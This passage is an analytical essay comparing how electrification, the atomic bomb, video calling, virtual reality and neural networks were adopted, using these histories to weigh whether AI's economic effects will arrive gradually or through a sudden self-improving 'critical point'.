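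The factory data don't clearly show the dip. Output per hour rose by 15% in the 1890s, 14% in the next decade and 12% in the one after, so growth slowed slightly but stayed positive. Output per unit of capital fell until 1919, but it had been falling since at least 1879, before factories had electric motors. Ristuccia and Solomou point out that some theories of general purpose technologies don't include an early slowdown. The J-curve is also hard to use during a dip, because firms that invest wisely and firms that waste money both use hours of work without producing more.

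### The argument that AI will take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to have its main economic effects over decades. They call AI a "normal technology", but they also count electricity as normal, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the argument of their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology* in four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people choose to use them, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. Remarks published by O'Reilly make the same point using the example of factory electrification, and describe this final adaptation as the step that takes longest.

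Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that later steps hold back earlier ones. Developers need experience from real use to improve a product, and in risky settings they can gain it only slowly. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, while self-driving cars have needed more than two decades of road trials. Much of what a company's employees know about their work is not written down, so a model cannot learn it from text.

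They expect the speed to depend partly on policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the argument, Narayanan recommends that governments promote diffusion. Their timescale therefore combines a forecast with advice. Second Thoughts notes that the advice includes keeping people in charge of AI systems even where removing the people would be quicker.

In *Big tech transitions are slow*, published by Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford reaches a similar conclusion from much larger changes. Agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, and he guesses that the transition to an "intelligence age" will take decades. He thinks sustained economic growth above 10% a year is possible in that age, so he disputes the speed of the change, not its size. His estimate continues a trend of roughly tenfold acceleration, but it rests on only two earlier transitions. If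 the next acceleration were a little larger than the last, the same method would give years instead of decades.

David and Wright had already warned against using the electrification of factories to predict when computers would raise productivity. By one measure, computers spread in the late twentieth century at almost exactly the same rate as one type of electric motor had from 1899 to 1914. David and Wright thought such matches were more likely than not to be coincidence. They argued that history could show it was too early to be disappointed in the computer, but not that a productivity surge must eventually come, or when. History likewise can't show that AI must produce a surge, or when it would.

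### Reasons AI could be faster

Most electrified factories in 1909 had to run their own generators, whereas people can use AI on devices they already own, as they could with ChatGPT at its launch. AI still needs data centres, but customers do not have to build their own. If expensive power caused much of the delay in factories, that part of the history is a poor guide to AI.

Some adoption figures support this. According to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that most people used AI only occasionally. In August 2024, use by 40% of adults amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That estimate is too old to describe AI use in 2026, but it shows how far the share of adults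 who use AI can differ from the share of working hours they spend using it.

AI might also do some of the reorganising. Second Thoughts suggests that it could adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies required people to restructure them. Factories adopting electric motors had to wait for engineers who could draw new floor plans, but a sufficiently capable model could study a firm's procedures, propose new ones and write the software to run them. This would relieve the shortage of skilled people that David describes. It would do less to shorten delays caused by machinery that a firm has already paid for, or by a regulator who wants several years of safety records.

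Another reply is that the slowest firms don't have to change if faster ones can replace them. Second Thoughts mentions start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. In the cost example, a newcomer with an electric factory makes each unit for $94, so it cannot drive out an old factory that needs only $90 to keep going. If the newcomer's building and machines cost $10 per unit instead of $18, its total falls to $86 and it can undercut the old factory. New firms that sell software or advice need few buildings, so they may reach this point much sooner than a new textile mill could, but new hospitals and power companies probably won't.

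Critics also object to drawing conclusions about AI from past technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. Conffab's *Horses* (2025), a repost of part of an essay, describes a change that started slowly and ended fast. Engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, and for the first 120 years this made no difference to horses. The essay dates the loss of 90% of American horses to between 1930 and 1950, so even the fast phase took twenty years.

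*AI as Normal Technology* assumes that people will keep specifying and supervising the work. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what happens if they don't. According to the post, people could move to mental work when machines replaced muscle, but there is no obvious equivalent if machines take over mental work too. The factory case offers little evidence on this possibility, because people planned every stage of electrification.

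## The atomic bomb

The United States built and used an atomic bomb less than seven years after scientists discovered nuclear fission. American factories, by comparison, took about forty years to get half their power from electric motors. One government paid to develop nearly all of the bomb's parts at once, so the project did not have to wait for other industries to develop them. The bomb was also a jump in capability, whereas the parts of the digital camera had improved gradually.

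### A threshold set by physics

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is 0.9, then 100 splits cause 90 more, those cause 81, and the reaction dies out after about 1,000 splits in all. If k is 1.1, the same 100 splits cause 110 more, those cause 121, and the hundredth round of new splits has about 1.4 million.

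In a small piece of fissile material, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they can split another nucleus. A larger piece loses a smaller proportion of them, so k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, rises with size. The critical mass is the amount of material at which k reaches 1. Adding material has little visible effect until then. This threshold is the same for every user, and a lower price doesn't change it.

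At first nobody knew how large the critical mass was. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts that a French estimate of May 1939 was many tons. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain, calculated an amount small enough for an aircraft to carry. Scientists could calculate what a bomb would do long before they could say how much work it would take to build one. A British government report of July 1941 predicted the size of the explosion to within a factor of four. Its cost estimate was $20 million for a plant that could make ten uranium bombs a year, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

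### Several routes at once

In Ord's breakdown of the requirements for a bomb, every programme needed the basic science, strong political support and a finished weapon. But the weapon could use either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, or plutonium, which reactors make from the common form.

When any one of several technologies would be enough, each additional one makes the product's likely date earlier, whereas each additional required part makes it later. In the earlier twenty-year example, the product needed all three parts and had a median date of nearly year 16. If any one of them had been enough, the median would have been just after year 4.

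The Manhattan Project, the American programme that began in earnest in 1942, pursued both uranium-235 and plutonium. Separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium was extremely laborious because the two are chemically identical. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that scientists had identified seven separation methods in 1941, and that the project eventually used three. The project built reactors to produce plutonium, and its chemists studied twelve ways to extract it.

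The project also worked on two weapon designs. The gun-type design, which fired one piece of fissile material at another, was fairly simple. Implosion, which compressed the material, was so difficult that Ord doubts it would have been ready in time without three particular experts. The gun-type design proved unsuitable for plutonium, but by then the Americans had already considered implosion. Ord suggests that if they had recognized the problem earlier, they might have given up on plutonium.

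Pursuing so many routes was expensive. The programme had cost $1.83 billion by the end of the war, about nine days of American war spending, and it employed more than 125,000 people at its peak. Oak Ridge, the main uranium site, took 60% of the money, and the plutonium plant at Hanford took 20%. Scientific research and weapon design together took only 8%. To save time, the project's leaders decided in November 1942 to skip pilot plants and go straight from research to full-scale production.

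RAND Corporation economists studying military research in the 1950s used the project as an example of when duplicated effort is worthwhile. As Lenfle summarises their work, parallel attempts make sense when nobody knows which approach will succeed and there is no time to try them one by one. Beyond three or four, each additional attempt adds little. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, three give an 87.5% chance that at least one succeeds, and a fourth adds only about 6 percentage points.

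In the standard theory, managers compare the attempts and keep the best. Lenfle points out that the Manhattan Project also combined attempts. Late in the war, its engineers realised that the methods of enriching uranium worked best at different stages, so they ran them in sequence. The project did not necessarily find the best method. It abandoned the centrifuge, which small teams got working after the war. The centrifuge later became far more efficient than the other methods.

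The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Ord finds it remarkable that two such different routes to a bomb finished within three days of each other after three years of intensive work. He attributes this partly to coincidence and partly to planning, because the project had enough money to help whichever route was falling behind. Rosenberg observed that bottlenecks attract effort from firms acting separately, whereas in the bomb project a single management could direct the effort.

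All five major powers in the war attempted a bomb, but planning did not guarantee success. Ord describes how a single mistake could block a route to the bomb. German scientists mismeasured the properties of graphite and concluded that it was unsuitable for reactors. They never found the error, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Germany also had fewer exceptional scientists and gave the work less priority, so the graphite mistake was only one cause of its failure.

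### How the measure changes the result

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, includes the bomb in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of possible jumps in technology. Its *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in the energy released per unit of weight, meaning that explosives would have taken that long to match the Nagasaki bomb at the old rate of progress.

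According to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, but by 1945 the best was about 4,500 times as effective, an increase of at least eleven doublings. If that increase equals 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, explosives had previously doubled in power about once every 600 years.

The size of the jump in years depends on the rate assumed for earlier progress. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa 2022) reports that conventional explosives improved by 20% in the century before 1945. At that rate they would double every 380 years, which would make the jump about 4,200 years. AI Impacts also tried other assumptions and still found more than 3,000 years. The comparison slightly understates the jump, because it counts the weight of the whole atomic bomb but only the explosive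 material in earlier weapons.

The atomic bomb brought no clear jump in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 2014 dollars, while one more Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace. Including development, the nine bombs made by the end of the 1946 tests averaged about $111,000 for each ton replaced.

| Measure | Before August 1945 | First atomic bombs |
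|---|---|---|
| Energy by weight | Less than twice that of TNT | About 4,500 times that of TNT |
| Cost per ton of TNT or equivalent, 2014 dollars | $10,400 | $16,800, or $111,000 with development |
| Deaths from one raid | 100,000 (Tokyo, March 1945) | 140,000 within five months (Hiroshima) |

AI Impacts calls the cost evidence weak. The estimate of about $25 million for one more bomb comes from a story in which the pilot gave that figure when an admiral asked him, just before take-off, what his bomb had cost. Ord calculates $97 million for each uranium bomb, which produced a smaller explosion. The TNT price, however, leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb and the cost of delivering it. If an aircraft could carry five tons, dropping 20,000 tons of TNT would take 4,000 flights, while the atomic bomb needed one. Counting the cost of aircraft and crews might therefore reveal a jump in cost-effectiveness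 that the price of explosives does not show.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, considers why cost might change more smoothly than power. One theory is that people start a project as soon as it is worth the money, so projects rarely become bargains suddenly. She doubts this explains the bomb, because a few years earlier even physicists generally thought it impossible, and nobody had been waiting for the price to fall. Another theory is that people look hardest for improvements in what they care about most, so those things improve in many small steps. The bomb gives this some support, since armies cared about cost as well as weight.

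Neither measure reflects the bomb's effect on the war. Japan announced its surrender six days after the bombing of Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union had also attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria on the day of the bombing. Ord considers it unclear whether the Soviet invasion alone would have been enough to make Japan surrender. He thinks the bomb's most remarkable military effect was on morale, which no one could have predicted from weight or price.

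### Why the first bomb was already useful

Korzekwa argues that most first versions of a technology are nearly useless, and that the atomic bomb is the clearest exception he knows. His explanation is that the material was extremely scarce, the work was secret and the government wanted a weapon quickly, so the scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything. He thinks that under normal conditions they would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon. Park (2023) notes in *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?* that the first nuclear test took place only weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

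His critics reply that the physics alone explains the result. Making the fissile material was the hardest part, and a programme that had enough for a chain reaction also had enough for a huge explosion. A deliberately weak test device would have saved little. They add that the uranium bomb was a crude and inefficient first version, yet far more powerful than any conventional bomb.

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, offers a similar explanation. Nuclear reactions release roughly 100,000 times as much energy by weight as chemical ones, with nothing in between. A large physical advantage doesn't always produce a jump, since the first jet cars to beat ordinary cars were only slightly faster. But she argues that the need for a critical mass ruled out feeble nuclear weapons, so the first one had to be powerful. She calls her guesses speculative and is unsure how much weaker the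 first weapons could have been.

Korzekwa answers that an early test device need not have been weaker. It could instead have been too large and heavy for an aircraft to carry. This is a good reply, since a powerful device is useless as a bomb if it cannot reach its target. The laser also supports him. It had a great physical advantage over other light sources, but the first one made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Its inventor could start with something impractical because trials were cheap. One comparison is not much evidence, but it suggests that the bomb's power came from physics and that the first version was usable because of wartime conditions.

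Korzekwa infers that a multi-billion-dollar government project could produce an AI system whose first version is dangerous or strategically valuable. However, money alone would not recreate the conditions of 1945, because the Manhattan Project could not run cheap trials, whereas AI developers can usually test a new method on a small model before paying for a large one.

### Does AI have a critical mass?

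Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, has compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. As Grace explains the analogy, making AI more intelligent might have little effect until it reaches a critical level. Each improvement would then help the AI find the next, and progress would be much faster than when people did the work.

The arithmetic is the same as for fission. Suppose each improvement lets an AI system find k further improvements of the same size. If k is 0.5, one improvement by people leads to two in total. If k is 0.9, it leads to ten, and if k is 0.99, it leads to a hundred. Above 1, the process continues without people. If k rose gradually, progress would speed up noticeably before that critical point. But k could also fall as the easy improvements ran out. Each round would also take time for training and testing, whereas a round of fission in a bomb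 takes a tiny fraction of a second.

Grace warns against confusing critical mass with the historical jump in explosives. Critical mass explains why a pile of uranium suddenly becomes reactive, while the 7,000-year jump came mainly from the difference between chemical and nuclear energy. She sees no obvious equivalent of that difference in AI. AI could have a critical point even if its history so far were smooth, and the bomb's abrupt arrival doesn't make one more likely.

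Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison in *AGI is not a milestone*, written in 2025 after OpenAI released its model o3. They call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks. An explosion leaves no doubt that a bomb works, and using the bomb had immediate effects. They argue that people won't agree on when AGI has arrived. Some commentators already called o3 a form of AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. They also argue that AGI's economic effects would take decades, as in their account of AI as a normal technology.

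They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world outside the system. People decide how much power to give it when they decide what it may do without supervision. So even a large jump in capability need not cause a loss of control.

The contrast Narayanan and Kapoor draw is strongest for changes that need millions of users. The bomb's effect was immediate partly because it needed only one user, the government that had paid for it, trained the crews and modified the aircraft. An AI company that uses its own system for research is in a similar position, because it can start without waiting for the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would produce unlimited acceleration, citing the cost of computing and the need for real-world experience. But they concede that they could be wrong and that self-improvement might cause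 some sudden effects even if most adoption stayed slow, so they consider early warning systems important.

The bomb was also much harder to observe before it exploded. The American programme was secret, although Ord reports that Soviet scientists guessed in 1940 that it existed when prominent physicists' names began disappearing from journals. An AI company could likewise pass an important threshold in its research without outsiders knowing.

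A series of AI-made improvements, each leading to larger or faster ones, would be evidence for a critical point if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed roughly constant. If AI did most of the research but progress hardly accelerated, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that other bottlenecks matter more. If productivity changed slowly for years after large gains in AI test results, that would support their view of adoption, but would not settle whether AI can improve itself. The bomb would be a better analogy if one developer's private use of a new system changed something important outside the company within weeks, such as the balance of military power.

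## Video calling and virtual reality headsets

Companies announced several times that the parts for video calling and virtual reality were ready, but most potential customers didn't buy the products. Cameras, smartphones, factory motors and the atomic bomb all eventually succeeded, so on their own they would suggest that a product succeeds once its parts are ready. Unlike the bomb, which needed only one user, a video call needs at least two people who have the equipment and want to be seen, and for decades companies had trouble finding them.

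### The Picturephone

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964. That year it also opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington, where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27, according to *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* in Invention & Technology.

Service for offices began in Pittsburgh in 1970, with eight companies as the first customers. TechSpot's *Watch the world's first video conferencing call* (2020) reports that New York was supposed to start at the same time but withdrew because its telephone network wasn't good enough. Customers paid $150 for installation and $160 a month, which included 30 minutes of calls. That comes to $5.33 a minute, or about $35 a minute in 2020 dollars.

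The picture took up about 300 times as much bandwidth as the sound. Each set therefore needed three pairs of wires instead of the usual one, with an amplifier every mile. Over distances of more than six miles, AT&T had to convert the signal to digital form, which made the picture less clear. The screen was about five inches square and showed a black-and-white image of 250 lines, about half as many as a television's.

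AT&T officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. Pittsburgh had 33 sets after a year and, according to BizTech (2017), five by July 1974. Engadget puts the total in use in 1973 at about 450; the forecast for 1975 was more than 200 times that number. AT&T had spent half a billion dollars on research and development by then.

A. Michael Noll, who worked at Bell Labs and later did market research at AT&T, thought the company had misled itself. In a 1992 article quoted in NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*, he wrote that once top managers had committed to a product, market researchers passed on only the good news.

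### Missing parts or missing demand?

In *And now this*, AT&T's corporate historian Hochheiser (2015) gives three possible reasons why the Picturephone failed. It worked only if the other person had one too, it was expensive, and people disliked it. He considers the last reason the most damning. The set was always on by default, and people did not want to be seen all the time.

The first two reasons, missing complements and a high price, might go away with time. Pittsburgh's 33 sets allowed 528 possible pairs of callers, while five sets allowed ten. The third reason is about demand, which better engineering might never change.

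In *Anatomy of a failure*, Noll blamed a lack of demand almost entirely. He argued that technology and cost had little to do with the failure, because seeing the other person added little to a telephone call and sometimes made it worse. When he asked audiences at his lectures about videophones, some people wanted to see the person they were calling, but hardly anyone wanted to be seen, and several said they would pay extra not to have video.

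Sales of the Picturephone can't show whether he was right. In 1970 the service was expensive, the picture was poor and there was almost nobody to call, so it would probably have failed even if people had liked the idea. AT&T's Picturephone Meeting Service of the mid-1970s is better evidence. It linked public meeting rooms in several cities, so customers didn't have to buy a set or persuade anyone else to buy one, and it had full-motion video and good sound. Noll recalls in Fierce Network that it failed even at promotional prices and that AT&T's own employees made little use of it.

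But they did have to travel to a special room. Noll's own research found that video suited regular meetings where people mainly exchanged information, and that the equipment had to be on the customer's premises. So the service still lacked something customers needed, though it was a location on their premises rather than an electronic part. Noll nevertheless concluded, "The issue is not and has never been technology."

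Kraut and Fish (1995), in *Prospects for video telephony*, replied that he had overstated the failure, because costs were falling, compression was improving, and people in recent field trials had kept using their videophones. They expected households to use video mostly for routine social calls. Kraut, Rice and colleagues (1998), in *Varieties of social influence*, followed a company for 18 months after it introduced two competing video systems. Employees whose jobs involved the most communication were the most likely to use video, but people also used a system more when more of their colleagues used it.

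That finding makes Noll's lecture polls weaker evidence. Someone who sees no use for a videophone when nobody else has one may want one once everybody does, and a show of hands can't measure that. Because demand depends partly on how many people already have the product, a product that fails for lack of users can look the same as one that fails for lack of a complement. Even so, Kraut and colleagues acknowledged in 1998 that commercial video telephones had generally failed despite large improvements in cost and quality.

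### The parts arrive

AT&T tried again in 1992 with the VideoPhone 2500, which sent colour video over a single ordinary telephone line. According to Discover, the phone divided its tiny picture of 112 by 128 pixels into 224 square blocks. Ten times a second, a chip compared each block with the previous frame and sent only the blocks that had changed, so the wallpaper behind a caller used no capacity after the first frame.

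The public seemed interested before the launch, when AT&T had several hundred enquiries a week, according to Tech Monitor. But enquiring did not commit anyone to paying the phone's $1,499 price. The phone also had poor picture and sound, and it could not connect to a rival videophone that used a different compression method. AT&T cut the price by $500 the next year and had given up by 1995, according to Digital Trends.

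At about the same time, companies that sold video systems to offices told Computer Business Review that convergence had arrived. They said that the hardware and software were available and worked, and that the industry had settled the main standards. Yet most executives had never held a video meeting. Many companies bought equipment in the 1990s, but Wiegand and Sullivan recall in *The picturephone is here. Really* that it typically went unused.

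Engineers kept improving compression because digital video had uses besides video calling, according to *A Fuller Form Of Communication*. Households bought broadband for the web, and later bought cheap webcams. Skype, launched in 2003, added free video calls between computers a few years later. In 2010 Apple introduced FaceTime on an iPhone with a front-facing camera. By then, millions of people could make video calls at no extra cost with equipment they had bought for other reasons.

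Observers still doubted that many people would make video calls. Computerwoche's *Will videoconferencing replace the telephone?* (2010) judged video calls nearly as practical as voice calls but unlikely ever to become the usual way to call. Techdirt's *After 46 Years Of Unfulfilled Hype And Promises* (2010) found no real market for adding video to daily calls, though it expected people to use video for technical support or to show a nurse a child's rash. These writers knew that the parts were ready, but forty years of failed launches gave them good reason to think that demand was missing.

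### The jump in 2020

Internet calling grew during the 2010s. TeleGeography's *Before FaceTime* reports that international traffic on internet services passed that of telephone carriers in 2016, but its figures don't separate video from voice. When the Covid-19 pandemic closed offices and schools, the video service Zoom reported that its daily meeting participants rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020. Zoom counted a person once for each meeting they joined, so the number of people was smaller, but the increase was still large.

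The lockdowns of 2020 had suddenly taken away the main alternative, meeting in person, and this lowered the standard that video calling had to meet. No part of the technology had improved twentyfold in three months. In the worked example with three parts, the standard rose because the old product improved.

The lockdowns also affected nearly everyone at once, which matters more for a meeting than for a product people use alone, because everyone in a meeting has to be willing to use video. Suppose that 30% of people are willing, each independently of the others. Both people in a pair are then willing 9% of the time, and all five members of a group about 0.24% of the time. If willingness rises to 90%, these figures become 81% and 59%. Tripling willingness therefore increases the share of possible five-person meetings more than 200-fold. Families and colleagues influence each other's willingness,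 so the true effect would be smaller.

A pandemic in 1975 could not have made video calling common, because the United States had only a few hundred Picturephones. Convergence was therefore necessary, but in the ten years before the 2020 pandemic it had not been sufficient. Someone tracking bandwidth and camera prices could have said by about 2010 that mass video calling was possible, but could not have predicted from those trends that it would arrive in 2020. Without the pandemic, the change might have taken much longer.

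The sceptics had been partly right about what people wanted. Much of the new use was for scheduled meetings, which Noll had identified in the 1980s as suitable for video, and people joined them from their own premises, which he had said was necessary. Families also used video for the social calls that Kraut and Fish had expected. AT&T, by contrast, had imagined adding a picture to every ordinary telephone call.

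### Virtual reality

A virtual reality headset shows each eye a slightly different picture and redraws both pictures as the wearer's head turns. If the pictures lag behind the head, many people feel sick. The headsets of the 1990s had low-resolution screens, slow sensors, and computers too weak to draw the pictures well. Nintendo's Virtual Boy of 1995 stood on a table and didn't track head movements, which avoided some of these problems, but it displayed everything in red on black. Nintendo withdrew it within a year.

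Smartphones later made the missing parts cheap, because phone manufacturers needed small, sharp screens and motion sensors in huge numbers. The start-up Oculus used such parts in a headset it offered to backers on the website Kickstarter in 2012. Facebook, now Meta, bought Oculus in 2014 for about $2 billion.

In April 2016 the research firm IDC predicted that more than 110 million virtual and augmented reality headsets would ship in 2020. (Augmented reality adds computer images to the wearer's view of the real world.) The highest annual total so far is 11.2 million, in 2021, about a tenth of the forecast, according to IDC figures in TelecomLead's *AR/VR headset market faces 2025 decline before strong rebound in 2026*. The forecast included headsets that used the buyer's phone as the screen, a design manufacturers later abandoned, so the two figures don't cover quite the same products.

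IDC's later forecasts looked only a year or so ahead, but they also expected a recovery too soon.

| Forecast made | Year of recovery | Predicted growth in shipments | IDC's later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 2024 | Over 46% | 10% |
| 2025 | 2026 | 87% | 9.5% (estimate during 2026) |
| 2026 | 2027 | 78.6% | Not yet known |

The first row comes from IDC's *AR/VR Headset Market Forecast to Decline 8.3% in 2023* (2023) and TelecomLead, and the estimates from 2026 are in IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools*. In June 2025 an IDC research director said the market was "reaching a critical tipping point" (IDC, 2025). He was partly describing a shift between types of device, which did happen. In the second quarter of 2026, total shipments grew 5.1% from a year earlier, but only because shipments of extended reality glasses, which are lighter and suit uses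 such as watching video, rose 79.8%. Combined shipments of virtual reality headsets and mixed reality headsets, which also show the wearer's surroundings, fell about 23%.

Meta, the largest manufacturer, has done badly with its Quest headsets. Ubrani and Llamas (2026) report that Quest shipments fell 42.3% in 2025, partly because of supply problems and partly because few people except keen gamers wanted one. Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes them, lost about $88 billion between late 2020 and mid-2026 (Sims, *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026*, 2026). It lost another $4.13 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $443 million (Output Lag, *Meta Quest headset sales are down*, 2026).

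UploadVR's *Meta CFO* (2026) reports that much of the money behind these losses goes into research on augmented reality glasses, not just headsets, and the glasses are not yet for sale as a mass product. But Meta is now spending less on the whole effort. Meta (2026) expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, as it moves money to other areas, mainly AI.

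Higher prices may explain some of the recent decline. In April 2026 Meta raised the prices of its Quest 3 and 3S headsets because memory chips had become more expensive, and IDC expects demand from AI to keep the chips scarce beyond 2027. Digital cameras and early headsets benefited from other industries' demand for their parts, but when supply is short, sharing parts with other industries can make a product worse value than it was the year before.

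The Quest 3 and 3S were nevertheless a fair test of whether better parts would attract more buyers. George Jijiashvili of the research firm Omdia says in ICT Business' *XR Headwear Shipments Fell 39 Percent in 1H26* that the headsets had better specifications at affordable prices but did not expand the audience much. Kodak's Photo CD had likewise offered families higher resolution, but few adopted it.

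### Is virtual reality merely early?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, still believes that inadequate parts are holding back the metaverse, his term for shared virtual worlds. In an interview reported in Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*, he said he had expected the metaverse to arrive before very advanced AI. AI came first, and holographic displays are still not affordable in a form that everyone could wear. He misjudged the order even though few people had better information about both technologies.

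His explanation could be right. People who said in 1975 that video calling was merely early were right, although they had to wait 45 years. The historian Kenneth Lipartito, quoted in NYU Poly Archives' *Illusion of Failure*, argues that after a bold project such as the Picturephone fails, others continue in the same direction. Growing sales of lighter glasses also fit the view that bulk keeps people from wearing headsets. But someone who buys glasses to watch films on a large virtual screen may have no interest in virtual worlds, so those sales don't show that lighter headsets would sell.

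Weak sales cannot disprove the claim that virtual reality headsets are "merely early," because every headset has some fault that supporters can blame. To make the claim testable, supporters would have to name the missing part in advance, say how good or cheap it must be, and predict what buyers will do within a few years of getting it. If the part arrives and buyers don't respond as predicted, the explanation has failed.

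Omdia's forecast comes closer to this. According to Communications Today, Omdia expects shipments of standalone headsets to fall to 4.7 million in 2026 and fall again in 2027, then recover to 5 million in 2028 if Apple introduces a more accessible Vision Pro around that time. If Apple does so and shipments keep falling, the price of Apple's headset was not holding the market back. However, 5 million would be only a slight recovery, and Apple may never release the product.

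Meta plans to sell its VR Glasses in spring 2027 for $1,299.99. Zuckerberg calls them the first virtual reality experience in a pair of glasses. He has also said that Meta will now release new devices only after "major breakthroughs", according to GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3*. Good sales at that price would be strong evidence that bulk was the main obstacle to adoption, but poor sales would be weak evidence against this, because the high price could also explain them.

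A trial could test that explanation. Meta could lend the glasses free to people who have never owned a headset, then check six months later how many still wear them each week. It would have to lend them to whole groups of friends or colleagues, since people with nobody to meet in a virtual world might give up, just as Pittsburgh's last five Picturephone subscribers had little use for their sets because they had so few people to call.

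## Neural networks, chat assistants and coding agents

For decades, researchers wanted a program that could name the objects in a photograph, but they lacked the parts to build a good one. In 2012 three people at the University of Toronto entered a program called AlexNet in a public contest, and it made over a third fewer mistakes than the runner-up. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten years later, and coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, spread in 2025 and 2026. All three developments looked sudden and relied on older parts, but they differ in which part came last and in how much changed afterwards.

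### Image recognition in 2012

A neural network is a long series of simple sums. Each connection multiplies a number by a weight, and training the network means finding weights that give the right answers. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, is a way to find them. A program compares the network's answer with the correct one, works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error.

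Suppose a network has two weights, 0.5 and 2, and multiplies its input by both. For an input of 1 it outputs 1, but the correct output is 2. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by twice the increase, while a small increase in the second raises it by half the increase. Backpropagation therefore changes the first weight four times as much. If it adds 0.2 to the first and 0.05 to the second, the output rises to 1.435, and another round brings it closer to 2.

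AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, had 60 million weights, according to their paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)*. Setting that many weights takes far more examples and computing power than anyone had in 1986.

People buying video game hardware paid for the development of the chips later used to train neural networks. A graphics chip draws a scene by doing the same calculation for thousands of pixels at once, and a neural network also needs the same calculation done many times. In 2007 the chip company Nvidia released software that let people program its graphics chips for other work. The Toronto team trained AlexNet in five or six days on two cards made for video games.

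The examples had no such customers, unlike the camera's sensor and the smartphone's battery, which other industries had paid to improve. A university group led by Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs, and released it in 2009. Pinecone, a database company, recounts that most researchers dismissed it as too large and complex. Programs of the time struggled with 12 categories of object, and ImageNet had 22,000.

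The annual ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 of the categories and allowed five guesses per picture. In the first two years every team got at least 25% of the pictures wrong. In 2012 AlexNet got 16.4% wrong and the runner-up 26.2%. (A version with extra training pictures reached 15.3%, the figure that writers often quote.)

AlexNet's improvement was large but not a discontinuity by the standard that AI Impacts used for the atomic bomb. The lowest error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in a year, from 28.2% in 2010 to about 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points the next year, which was nearly four years' progress at the earlier rate, so it came about three years early. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also uses the logarithm of the error rate, which puts AlexNet four years early, and its reciprocal, which puts it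 six years early. These may be fairer measures, because cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is probably harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. All three results are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

But the earlier trend is based on only two contests. If the 2011 winner had improved by 1 point instead of 2.4, the same calculation would put AlexNet almost ten years ahead. So although the available record doesn't prove there was a big jump, it can't show that progress in image recognition was smooth.

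Researchers adopted the new method much faster than families adopted digital cameras. A chart in *What Does an AI Revolution Look like?*, a post on the personal blog Entropic Thoughts, shows that one or two contest entries used deep learning (networks with many layers) in 2012 and almost all did the following year. Switching was easy because the paper was public, shops sold the graphics cards, and a shared test left little doubt about which method was better. People who wanted to replace a human at the same task still had to wait for better accuracy. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* reports that the better of two human annotators had an error rate of 5.1%, less than a third of AlexNet's.

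The pictures were the last major part to arrive, and three more years passed before anyone used them to full effect. As with the smartphone, fitting the parts together was a separate problem. Krizhevsky and his colleagues first had to write fast software for the graphics chips, and they used a new method to keep such a large network from simply memorising its training pictures.

### ChatGPT and the free web page

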